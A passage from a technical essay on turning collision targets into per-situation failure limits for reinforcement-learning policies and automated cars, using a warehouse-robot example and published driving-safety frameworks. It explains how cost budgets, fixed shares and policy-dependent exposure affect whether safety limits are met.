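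Lunar Lander, a simulated task in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, is close to this form. Each episode begins with a spacecraft moving and rotating at random speeds above the landing pad, and the policy must land it.

An episode can instead be a whole trip, with situations arising along the way. The first state is an idle robot at its charger, and the arrival rates depend on what happens during the trip. A policy that takes a busier aisle may meet more people, so changing the policy can change both factors in the table. Mestres and colleagues' drone task is an example. Some obstacles move towards the drone during the episode, but others move at random, and how often the drone meets those depends partly on its route.

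Only the first definition makes the arrivals independent of the policy, and it does so by construction. In the warehouse, however, the policy has already chosen the robot's speed by the time a person steps out, so a simulator that always starts the emergency at walking pace may misrepresent a policy that drives faster.

The two definitions also need different limits. A year contains 10,000 trips but 1,101 emergencies, so a limit of 0.01 collisions a year is 10⁻⁶ per trip or 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ per emergency. A developer who applied the per-trip limit to emergency episodes would require a policy nine times safer than the owner wanted.

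The average violation probability per emergency also depends on how often each emergency occurs. With the frequencies in the table, it is 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the limit. If a simulator began a third of its episodes with each situation, the same policy would average 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, because sensor dropouts would make up a third of the episodes instead of about a thousandth. Simulating rare emergencies more often is a sensible way to practise them, but the developer then has to weight the results by the real frequencies before comparing them with the target.

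### Cost budgets and probability limits

Wagener and colleagues assign a violation a cost of 1 and end the episode when one occurs, so a budget is equal to a limit on violation probability. Changing either condition changes what the budget means. If a collision has a cost of 0.1 instead of 1, a budget of 10⁻⁶ allows 10⁻⁵ collisions per trip, ten times the owner's limit. Assigning a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, without ending the episode, usually makes the budget stricter than the limit.

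When the cost is 1 per unsafe step, there is a limit to how far the two constraints can differ. Let n be the number of steps in an episode and U the number of unsafe steps. An episode with a violation has between 1 and n unsafe steps, so

P(violation) ≤ E[U] ≤ n × P(violation).

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses the left-hand inequality to get a probability guarantee from ordinary algorithms. It keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below the tolerated violation probability δ, so the violation probability cannot exceed δ. The right-hand inequality shows that this limit on expected steps can exclude policies that meet the probability limit, including some with as many as nδ expected unsafe steps.

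For a warehouse trip of 600 steps, a budget of 10⁻⁶ unsafe steps guarantees that a policy meets the owner's limit. The smallest budget that never excludes an acceptable policy is 6 × 10⁻⁴. A budget between these two could reject a policy that meets the limit and accept one that does not.

Developers who quote the average safety per step can easily miss how risk adds up over a trip. A policy that is safe on 99% of steps could take six unsafe steps on every 600-step trip, even though it seems to meet a 1% limit. To guarantee that at most 1% of trips include an unsafe step, the average safety per step has to be at least 1 − 0.01/600, or about 99.998%.

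The strict budget may also reduce the reward, since it rules out some acceptable policies. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* shows that the loss is at most λ × δ × (n − 1)/n, provided that the policy can represent any behaviour. The multiplier λ measures how much reward the best policy would gain from a slightly looser constraint. A smaller δ lowers this bound unless λ rises to compensate, so at a limit of 10⁻⁶ the strict budget might sacrifice very little reward.

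### Training with a probability gradient

An algorithm that limits the violation probability directly needs to know which changes to the policy would make violations rarer. The formula in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* is

gradient of P(safe episode) = average of S × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + …).

S is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. Each g is the gradient of the log-probability of the action the policy took at that step, so moving the policy in that direction makes the action more likely. The algorithm therefore reinforces every action in a safe episode. An ordinary reward gradient credits an action only for rewards that come after it, but the safety formula credits each action for the whole episode, because an early violation makes the episode unsafe whatever the policy does later.

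An unsafe episode adds nothing to this average, which wastes data. The paper therefore gives a second version that replaces the future part of S with an estimate of the probability of staying safe from that step onwards. An episode that fails on its last step can then contribute through its earlier actions.

The training method, a primal-dual algorithm, adds λ × P(safe episode) to the reward and adjusts λ during training. With a 5% limit, each unsafe episode raises λ by 0.95 units and each safe one lowers it by 0.05, so λ stays roughly level when one episode in twenty is unsafe.

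In the Lunar Lander experiment, the spacecraft had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the episode, and the limit on violations was 5%. Ten training runs for each method, with 200 test episodes per run, gave these averages:

| Method | Episodes with a violation |
| --- | --- |
| No safety constraint | 15.7% |
| Expected-cost constraint | 11.0% |
| Probability constraint, first gradient | 6.7% |
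| Probability constraint, second gradient | 4.7% |

Only the second gradient met the limit. It also earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained policy.

These averages can hide bad policies. In CarGoal1, a simulated navigation task in the same paper, the average safety score was 99.1% with the probability constraint and 89.4% with the expected-cost constraint. The 89.4% average has a spread of ±29.8 percentage points. If that is a standard deviation, it is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100% with that average, so most of the evaluations must have scored near 100% and a few near zero.

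The paper's theoretical guarantee also applies to an average, the mean violation probability over all the policies that the algorithm passes through during training, so the final policy could exceed the limit. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm brings the policy close to its best for the current λ before changing λ again, but in the experiments it took a single step each time.

The warehouse robot's limit would be much harder for this method to handle. A policy exactly at the limit has only a 1% chance of producing a violation in a batch of 10,000 episodes. In the other 99% of batches, S is always 1, so the first formula gives a sum that averages zero, and the algorithm would be following noise. When a violation did occur, λ would jump by almost 1 and take about a million safe episodes to come back down.

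Wagener and colleagues avoid the probability gradient. They begin with a backup policy that is safe from the starting point but may earn little reward. When the learning policy's proposed action appears more dangerous than the backup's by more than a set threshold, the backup takes over. The learner then receives a penalty, and the episode ends for the learner. An ordinary algorithm can learn from this, and the developer can later deploy the learned policy without the backup.

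If the intervention rule meets certain conditions, the deployed policy's violation probability is at most the backup's plus ε, where ε is how far the learner falls short of the best possible score on the penalised task. For the warehouse robot, those two numbers would have to total at most 10⁻⁶, and it would be very hard to verify that a neural network was that close to optimal.

### Certifying the probability

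Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, calculate an upper limit on the violation probability before they select a policy. Each episode has a cost allowance, and a violation occurs if the total cost, with later costs counting for less, exceeds it. Their method subtracts each cost from the allowance as the episode proceeds, so the current state, the remaining allowance and the time determine the chance that a given policy will exceed the allowance. At the end of the episode, that chance is either 0 or 1. One step earlier, it is the average of the chances at the possible next states, weighted by the probability of each state, and the method repeats this step back to the start. The calculation resembles working through an event tree from the end, with the remaining allowance recorded at each branch.

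The probabilities of the next states are unknown, so the algorithm samples every action in every state a fixed number of times. At each step, it then uses the worst probabilities that are statistically compatible with the samples. With high probability, the resulting violation probability is at least as large as the true one for every policy at once. Covering every policy matters because the algorithm picks its policy after seeing the data, and could otherwise pick one that looked safe in the samples only by chance.

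Lu and Yi tested this on a simulated battery in a small power grid, with 176 states, five actions and 145 candidate policies. They counted a discounted total overload above 0.30 as a violation and limited its probability to 15%. For comparison, they ran a method that limits expected cost. By Markov's inequality, the chance of exceeding 0.30 is at most the expected cost divided by 0.30, so keeping the expected cost at or below 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 guarantees that the 15% limit is met.

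With 5,000 samples of each action in each state, the certificate method chose the best acceptable candidate in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method could not certify any policy with 10,000 samples. With a million, it still earned 0.2% less reward. On a smaller artificial task with a 13% limit, it lost about 11%, so the loss from using expected cost varies a lot between problems.

This method's guarantee depends on conditions that a warehouse would not meet. The states must be few enough to list, the developer must be able to try any action in any state at will, and a planner must be able to search the certified policies. The method also gives less weight to later visits to bad states. In the smaller task, entering the one bad state counts as 1, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and the allowance is 0.50. A visit after step 13 counts as less than 0.50, so it is not a violation. The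 warehouse owner would want a collision at the end of a trip to count as much as one at the start.

For policies that choose their actions partly at random, Lu and Yi use a gradient method followed by an independent test. One run on the smaller task trained on 168 million simulated episodes. The algorithm then picked one of its policies at random and tested it on 602,267 fresh episodes, of which 12.62% contained a violation. Adding a margin for sampling error gave 12.79%, below the 13% limit, so the algorithm accepted the policy. The true violation rate was 12.60%. If a policy fails the test, the algorithm returns "unresolved" and no policy.

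This test applies to the policy the developer would deploy, which makes it more useful for a safety limit than an average over all of training. But the number of test episodes rises with the inverse square of the margin. At a limit of 10⁻⁶, the margin would have to be smaller than 10⁻⁶, and the same formula would require about 1.8 trillion episodes, far more than tests designed for rare events need.

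### Humanoid and flying robots

Mestres and colleagues train robots with too many states to list. Their theory covers a direct limit on the violation probability, but in practice that constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because violations gave too sparse a signal, so they used a cost per step instead. For an episode of n steps and a limit of δ, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/n, each safe step has a cost of −δ/n, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this allows at most δ expected unsafe steps per episode, which is the strict budget that Paternain and colleagues use. Mestres and colleagues also raise the cost of safe steps close to the boundary, so the robot learns to keep away from it.

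At each stage of training, a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization proposes a change to the policy. If the change satisfies the estimated safety constraint, the method accepts it. Otherwise, the method makes the closest change that does. The developer does not have to choose a penalty for violations.

The humanoid had to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres, crawl with its base and head low, and walk without tipping too far. Its limit on violations was 10% per ten-second episode. The drone had to fly to changing targets while staying at least 10 centimetres from obstacles and the edge of the arena, and its limit was 5%. Even this stricter limit is 50,000 times the warehouse robot's.

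In simulation, over five training runs per task, the new method produced far fewer violations than unconstrained proximal policy optimization (PPO). On the squatting task, it was also safer than two established constrained algorithms. Adding a well-chosen fixed penalty to PPO worked about as well on that task, but the right size of penalty varied between tasks. The policies then ran on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training. These demonstrations are good evidence that the behaviour carries over to hardware, but they do not measure a violation rate.

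A violation in these tasks is also much milder than an accident. A drone that passes 8 centimetres from an obstacle has broken the constraint but can carry on flying, so the violation rate is not a collision rate.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the performance in simulation. The number of simulated runs it requires grows with the number of parameters in the policy, and the squatting network has more than 160,000. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet this requirement or the guarantee's condition on step size, and that they cannot tightly bound the errors in their cost and gradient estimates.

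Discounting also weakens the theorem's guarantee. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so in a ten-second humanoid episode of 500 steps, the constraint gives an unsafe step at the end less than 1% of the weight of one at the start. With these settings, the theorem's upper bound on the violation probability is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the drone, with 1,000 steps, the bound is over 100.

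The training code estimates costs from short stretches throughout the episodes, so late violations count for more in practice than in the theorem. Mestres and colleagues also give a correction that would restore the intended limit. For the humanoid, it would divide the δ in the per-step cost by about 30, which would make the policy more cautious.

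## Dividing a target among types of situation

The engineer who designs the warehouse robot's emergency brake can't work directly from a limit on collisions per trip. She needs to know how often the brake may fail when a person steps out. To calculate that, somebody has to give each situation a share of the target and divide it by the situation's arrival rate:

limit on conditional violation probability = share × target / arrival rate.

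The robot's target is 10⁻⁶ collisions per trip, so an equal split allows each of its three situations 3.3 × 10⁻⁷.

| Situation | Arrival rate per trip | Limit | Robot's probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person steps out | 0.01 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails |
| Blocked aisle | 0.1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Passes |
| Sensor dropout | 0.0001 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | Passes |

The limit for sensor dropouts is 1,000 times looser than the limit for blocked aisles because dropouts are 1,000 times rarer. The robot exceeds the limit for people stepping out, even though its total of 8 × 10⁻⁷ meets the target.

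Developers of automated cars have worked out this backward calculation most explicitly. They usually set targets per hour of driving, so they state arrival rates per hour too.

### A blocked lane in a traffic jam

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They take their target from human drivers. In their example, a billion hours of manual driving produce 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, and the automated system has to beat those rates by a safety factor. (They chose their numbers for clarity and accept some loss of realism.)

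For a short-lived scenario, they calculate

injury rate = scenario rate × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability is conditional on the events before it. One of their scenarios is a partially blocked lane. A vehicle has stopped between two lanes, and the car ahead steers around it. The hazardous behaviour is that the automated car keeps to the centre of its lane and doesn't react.

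| Factor | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario rate | 0.02 per hour | Fleet data: one encounter every 50 hours |
| P(collision) | 1 | Without a reaction, the car always hits the vehicle |
| P(fatal injury) | 0.1 | Statistics on similar crashes |

They first suppose that the car never reacts. The rate of fatal injury would then be 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 per hour, or one every 500 hours, which is clearly unacceptable. They then allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tenth of the human death rate in their example, and solve for the missing factor:

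P(hazardous behaviour) = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The car is therefore allowed to fail to react in one encounter in two million. Confirming this directly would take about two million trials without a failure, which Werling and colleagues consider infeasible on the road or on a test track. They propose three largely independent channels, using radar, camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car brakes when at least two channels detect the obstacle, so each channel can be less reliable than the whole system and needs far fewer trials.

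Some scenarios need no limit. In another example, a tree falls between the automated car and the car in front. Werling and colleagues estimate that this happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour of driving. Even if the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, severe injuries would occur at a rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which they accept. They also advise changing the product in some cases, for instance by leaving out automatic lane changes if that function would need an unrealistically low failure rate.

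The injury probability has to come from the crashes this system would have. Suppose the car fails to react in one encounter in ten million at low speed and nine in ten million at high speed, the two speeds are equally common, and a collision is fatal with probability 0.02 at low speed and 0.18 at high speed. The simple averages are 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a failure to react and 0.1 for a fatal injury in a collision. But nine collisions in ten would happen at high speed, so the correct injury probability is 0.164, and multiplying the simple averages would understate the risk by almost 40%. Werling and colleagues recommend either using pessimistic values in such cases or splitting the scenario into smaller ones.

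The permitted probability covers misjudgements by the sensors and the software that interprets them, but not programming errors. No widely accepted method exists for measuring software reliability statistically, so the framework relies on the development rules in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 to keep such errors rare enough.

When Werling and colleagues simulate the blocked lane, the design misses its target badly. The chance of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, this gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. The car's initial speed matters most in the simulation. Lowering the system's top speed would make it much less useful, so they instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

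### Situations that last

Counting encounters works poorly for a situation such as following a lorry. The car may follow one for ten seconds or for an hour, and it can fail at any moment. For these situations, Werling and colleagues multiply the share of driving time by a failure rate:

injury rate = share of time × failures per hour in the situation × P(collision) × P(injury).

Take a car that spends 20% of its time behind lorries, with invented figures throughout. If half of its braking failures lead to a collision and one collision in a hundred is fatal, a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour allows

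10⁻⁹ / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁶ failures per hour behind a lorry.

Both formulas give injuries per hour, so an analyst can add their results. But the limit for the blocked lane is a probability of failure per encounter, while the limit for lorry-following is a rate of failure per hour. Werling and colleagues always set a safety requirement for lasting situations, because these take up so much driving time.

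### Pedestrians and driving speed

The permitted failure probability can also determine how fast a car may drive. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) starts from a "risk norm", the shortest acceptable average time between accidents of a given severity. The paper bases this norm on Swedish injury data and measures severity by impact speed. Impacts with pedestrians at less than 10 km/h may occur once in 100,000 hours, those at 10 to 20 km/h once in a million hours, and those above 40 km/h once in a billion hours.

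They express exposure as the average time between pedestrians appearing on the road. Because both quantities are times rather than rates, the division runs the other way:

permitted impact probability = time between pedestrians / required time between impacts.

Their assumed exposures give these limits:

| Road | Hours between pedestrians | Impact below 10 km/h | Impact at 10–20 km/h | Impact above 40 km/h |
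| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urban, 30 km/h | 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Urban, 50 km/h | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Urban, 70 km/h | 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Highway, 100 km/h | 10,000,000 | No limit | No limit | 1% |

Rodrigues de Campos, Kianfar and Brännström had used these ratios in 2021 in a method called precautionary safety. They simulate an existing car's braking to find the probability of each impact speed at each driving speed, and then choose a driving speed for each type of road that satisfies the norms. In Krook and colleagues' example, a car is driving at 60 km/h on a 70 km/h urban road. If a pedestrian appears, the car has a 5% chance of hitting them at 10 to 20 km/h. Such impacts would occur every 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 hours. The norm allows one every million hours, so the car has to drive more slowly there.

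Krook and colleagues use the ratio earlier, as a design requirement. A car driving at 70 km/h on that road must keep the probability of such an impact at or below 1%. They divide a permitted impact probability again among the parts of the car that sense, plan and act. A proof shows that no impact can happen while all three parts behave as specified and pedestrians move within assumed limits. If the three parts' probabilities of misbehaving add up to no more than that permitted probability, the car meets the requirement, even if the failures are linked. The assumption about pedestrians needs separate evidence.

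This method in effect gives each road type a share of the total in proportion to the time spent on it. A car that meets the norm during both its urban and highway hours also meets it overall, whatever the mix. But the method allows more collisions per pedestrian where pedestrians are rare. On the highway, the car could hit one pedestrian in a hundred at over 40 km/h and still comply, while on a 70 km/h urban road the limit is one in 100,000.

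### Pass marks for test scenarios

Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, had earlier proposed the same division for approving vehicles from simulated tests. Some of their rules are absolute. If all other road users behave reasonably, for example, a single collision fails the vehicle. Where others behave unreasonably, even a good system may sometimes crash, so they set an acceptable share of bad outcomes for each scenario:

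acceptable share = tolerated rate per hour / encounters per hour.

Each tolerated rate covers outcomes of a given severity or worse. Otherwise, a vehicle that was failing because it left too little space could improve its score by colliding instead.

Within a scenario, the tests must include variations in the same proportions as on real roads, but the tester can choose how many tests each scenario gets. This makes separate limits practical, since the tester can spend most of the simulation time on demanding scenarios and little on empty roads.

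Testing is still hard when the acceptable share is very small. Myers and Saigol take a limit of one severe outcome in 10 million tests and suppose that a tester runs exactly that many. A vehicle at the limit would have a 37% chance of causing none, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a vehicle is good enough. Two severe outcomes would not prove it unsafe either, because a vehicle at the limit has a 26% chance of causing two or more. (Myers and Saigol give 18%, which is the chance of exactly two.)

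Their proposal also has a gap, because it limits the rate of severe outcomes in each scenario but not the total. A vehicle that faces 100 scenarios and is at the limit in each would cause severe outcomes at 100 times the tolerated rate. Splitting "pedestrian steps out" into a daytime and a night-time scenario would double the allowance without changing the vehicle or the road. A regulator can prevent this by setting a total first and requiring the allowances for all scenarios to add up to it.

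A developer can solve the same kind of equation for the range of conditions a car must handle. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) sets the range so that the car meets conditions outside it no more often than a threshold hourly rate. In a hypothetical case where other cars cut in twice an hour and the threshold is 10⁻⁵ per hour, five in a million cut-ins may fall outside the range. Even if the car crashed in all of them, they would add only 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour.

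### Hazards at intersections

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculate forward from failure rates to accidents, so that designers can see how reliable each part of a car needs to be. Their simulated car is always in one of eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, driving fast or slowly (above or below 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h), and braking or not. The four braking states represent hazards, and accidents can happen only in these states.

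The rates of moving between states come from recordings of human drivers, and a hazard counts as present when a driver decelerates at 2 metres per second squared or more. Popov and colleagues treat hazards as external to the car, so they assume that an automated car would meet them as often as those drivers did. They also assume that the rates stay constant over time. When a hazard arrives, the car's perception may miss it, or its driving policy may respond wrongly. The policy here includes any safety monitor that checks its decisions.

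In one set of experiments, perception is perfect and only the policy can fail. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in every hazardous state, the chance of an accident exceeds 3% after 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving. Popov and colleagues put the chance of a serious accident at 1.2% and of a minor one at just over 2%, though elsewhere they give 1.2% for minor accidents, which would not fit the total. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the chance of any accident is well below 1%.

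The model's other rates are per hour. If the policy's failure rate is too, the result is close to what the formula for lasting situations gives. A car that spent a third of its time in hazardous states would have an expected

9,100 × 1/3 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.03 accidents.

A designer can also work backwards from an acceptable chance of an accident to the failure rate it requires. The chance of an accident is nearly proportional to the failure rate, so keeping that chance to at most 1% over 9,100 hours would require a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

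Popov and colleagues consider 3% a sign of poor safety, but whether it is depends on the target. It corresponds to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, a third of the 10⁻⁵ they cite as the average for German drivers. At 60 km/h, the car would have a serious accident about every 45 million kilometres. They report that human drivers go several million kilometres between injuries and hundreds of millions between deaths, so how the car compares with human drivers depends on how many of its serious accidents are fatal.

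The experiments on perception are more useful for deciding which situation to work on first. If the car overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident after 9,100 hours is about 0.1%. Overlooked hazards add most to that chance during fast driving between intersections, so Popov and colleagues would improve perception there first. They also find that accidents are far more sensitive to failures of the policy than to failures of perception. I am cautious about that comparison because one parameter is a rate and the other is a probability per hazard.

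### Fixed shares or a limit on the total

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) sets out the general rule for fixed shares.

In its example, *Bounding the Black Box* allows an emergency-braking sensor 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. Each type of failure gets its own limit. The sum of these limits, each weighted by how often the car meets the relevant conditions, must not exceed the overall limit. The paper describes the result as an engineering checklist for the regulator.

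Any policy that passes every item on such a list also meets the total, because the shares add up to the target. A policy that fails an item can still meet the total. The warehouse robot exceeds its share for people stepping out by 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per trip, but it stays below its shares for the other two situations by a combined 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, so it would pass a limit on the total alone.

Fixed shares rule out more of the ways to meet a total target as the number of situations grows. With three situations, each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected collisions from each situation. The points that meet a total target T fill a region with a volume of T³/6. Those that also meet three equal shares fill a cube with sides of T/3 and a volume of T³/27, which is 22% of that region. For n situations the fraction is n!/nⁿ, which is 0.04% for ten. Real policies aren't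 spread evenly through this space, so these fractions don't measure how many usable policies a developer would lose.

Unequal shares may suit a policy better. If the warehouse owner gave 60% of the target to people stepping out, 25% to blocked aisles and 15% to sensor dropouts, the limits would be 6 × 10⁻⁵, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻³, and the robot would pass all three. Any policy that meets the total would pass under some set of shares, so an owner who picks the shares after seeing the results is in effect applying only the limit on the total.

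*CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for monitoring AI risk over time, divides a total failure probability equally across three components and all future steps. With a total of 1% and 100 steps, each component would have a limit of one in 30,000 at each step. *CENTRY* notes that an equal split is easy to implement but not necessarily efficient, and that better information can justify unequal limits. In the warehouse, the robot would have to reduce its collisions with people by a third to meet the limit set by an equal split. That would prevent about one collision every 600 years, and it might require the robot to drive more slowly on every trip.

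Fixed shares are still easier to assign and test. The team that builds the brake can work to its own limit without waiting for results on sensor dropouts. If the robot exceeds a limit, the owner knows which situation to fix. A tester can simulate thousands of dropouts, although the real robot has only one a year, and compare the fraction that end in failure with a single limit. Checking the total instead requires a failure estimate and the right arrival rate for every situation before anyone can approve the robot.

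Separate limits also stop a developer from concentrating the risk on one group. If only the total were limited, a robot that never failed in the other two situations could hit one in every 10,000 people who stepped out, three times as many as the equal split allows. The NRC's restriction on offsetting a likely event with an unlikely one similarly limits how much a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another.

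Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, favour estimating the total risk. They multiply each scenario's exposure by the probability and consequences of a crash, then combine the results over all the conditions in which the car may drive. They argue that authorities need a result they can explain to politicians and the public, and that risk is a widely understood idea.

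Werling and colleagues use both kinds of limit. At the start of development, they reserve a provisional share of the target for each hazard. Once they know how well the system performs, they may move part of that share to another scenario, within limits. The decision to release the car depends on the total over all scenarios, partly because a change that helps in one scenario can do harm in another. For example, a car that brakes more readily for real obstacles may also brake more often for obstacles that aren't there.

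The warehouse robot could have the same problem. Suppose a more sensitive brake reduced its expected collisions per trip with people who step out, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, but sudden stops in blocked aisles raised expected collisions there from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. Under the equal split, the robot would now meet the limit for people but exceed the one for aisles, although its total had fallen from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁷.

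## When the policy changes how often situations arise

Every limit in the warehouse example depends on an arrival rate, and the owner measured those rates while the robot followed one policy. After retraining, the robot may take other aisles or travel at other times of day, so it may meet more or fewer people.

The policy's influence on the arrival rate is visible in a single step of a trip. The chance that the robot enters situation i at that step is the sum, over every state s outside the situation and every action a, of

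P(robot is in s) × P(policy chooses a in s) × P(a leads from s into situation i).

Adding these chances over all the steps of a trip gives E[Nᵢ]. The warehouse determines only the chance that action a leads into the situation. The policy determines which action the robot takes, and the robot's earlier actions affect how likely it is to be in s.

Encounters also differ in difficulty. A person may step out ten metres ahead of a slow robot or one metre ahead of a fast one. Let w(s) be the share of entries that begin in state s, and v(s) the chance that an entry beginning there ends in a violation. Then

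expected violations from situation i = E[Nᵢ] × sum over s of w(s) × v(s).

The sum is the conditional violation probability pᵢ. A new policy can change the number of entries, their difficulty (through w) and the robot's response to them (through v). A limit on pᵢ restricts the combined effect of difficulty and response, but not the number of entries.

### A route through busy aisles

Suppose the developer trains a new policy that takes a shorter route through busy aisles. The robot now meets people five times as often, but it is less likely to hit any one of them.

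| | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters per trip with people who step out | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Conditional violation probability | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Expected collisions per trip from these encounters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Expected collisions per trip from blocked aisles and sensor dropouts | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The new policy looks 60% safer per encounter, but it doubles the expected number of collisions with people who step out. The total rises to 0.013 collisions a year, above the target of 10⁻⁶. Busy aisles are probably also blocked more often, which would make the new policy's total higher than the table shows.

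Splitting the target equally ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The split set a limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter with a person stepping out, which the old policy fails and the new one passes. But the owner calculated that limit from the old arrival rate. At the new rate, the limit would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.05 = 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the new policy would exceed it by a factor of three.

The robot may not have become better at handling anybody. Suppose it still has the old 0.01 encounters per trip, with the old violation probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. It now also has 0.04 easy encounters per trip, with people who see it coming, and each of these has a violation probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. Each group contributes 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per trip, so the average violation probability over all 0.05 encounters is 10⁻⁶ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the figure in the table. The average is lower than before only because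 it includes the easy encounters.

### Why training can favour easy encounters

A training algorithm that enforces a limit c on the conditional probability can produce this dilution without anyone intending it. Let V be the number of violations in the situation during a trip, and N the number of entries. The limit E[V] / E[N] ≤ c is the same as

E[V] − c × E[N] ≤ 0.

An algorithm that handles constraints with a multiplier λ would therefore maximise reward − λ × (V − cN). Each collision lowers this objective by λ, but each encounter raises it by λ × c, so the robot in effect receives a small bonus for meeting people.

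Any additional encounter with a violation probability below c makes the constraint easier to satisfy. With c at 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, the old policy could meet the limit by adding eight easy encounters per 1,000 trips. Expected collisions with people would rise from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per trip, but the average violation probability per encounter would fall to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ because there would now be 0.018 encounters per trip. If the busy aisles are also quicker, the delivery reward also favors routes through them.

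A developer can avoid the bonus by training only on emergencies, starting each episode as somebody steps out. But the robot has already chosen its route by then, so this training can't discourage it from choosing routes with more emergencies.

The same limit can reject a policy that makes the warehouse safer. Suppose a third policy waits for people to clear an aisle before entering it. It has only 0.002 encounters per trip, but these are the hardest ones, each with a violation probability of 10⁻⁴. Expected collisions with people fall to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per trip, less than half of the old policy's figure. The policy still fails because its conditional probability is three times the limit.

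### Exposure in automated driving

Developers of automated cars run into this problem when they take arrival rates from existing traffic. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, criticise an example in ISO 21448, a standard that covers hazards from a car's intended design rather than from broken parts. The example writes the acceptable rate of harm as

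rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(nobody averts the harm) × P(severe injury),

with each probability conditional on the event before it. It takes the three probabilities from field data and solves for the rate of hazardous behaviour that the developer can tolerate.

Putze and colleagues object that these probabilities depend on the automated system. Even exposure to a scenario can depend on how the car plans its routes. In their example, plates of ice fall from a truck ahead. The car will be behind a truck more often if its route planner tends to choose motorways, or if its designers limit self-driving to traffic jams.

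Underestimating exposure also leads to too little testing. The standard's example sets the required test length at −ln(1 − α)/R hours, where R is the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the desired confidence. In an invented case, the developer accepts 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, a truck is ahead 10% of the time, and one in ten hazardous behaviours behind a truck injures somebody. R is then 10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 95% confidence requires 300,000 hours without a hazardous behaviour. If the car's policy chooses motorways so often that a truck is ahead half the time, R falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the required test length rises to 1.5 million hours. A developer who kept the old exposure figure would stop testing after 300,000 hours, a fifth of the required time.

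Putze and colleagues propose a more general formula, which adds up the risk over every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. They concede that all of its probabilities also depend on the system, so they want developers to validate every value for the particular system, or at least to justify leaving one out. They argue from examples and give no measured rates.

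Exposure figures often come from other people's driving. De Gelder and Op den Camp estimate exposure by counting scenarios in recorded traffic, and they assume that the recordings cover the conditions in which the automated car will operate. But the automated car may drive differently on the same roads. Suppose the recordings show two cut-ins an hour. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ an hour then lets designers leave five cut-ins in a million outside the range that the car must handle. If the automated car kept longer gaps, it might attract six cut-ins an hour. Cut-ins outside the same range would then occur at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, three times the threshold. Popov and colleagues' intersection model has a similar weakness, since its hazard rates come from human drivers.

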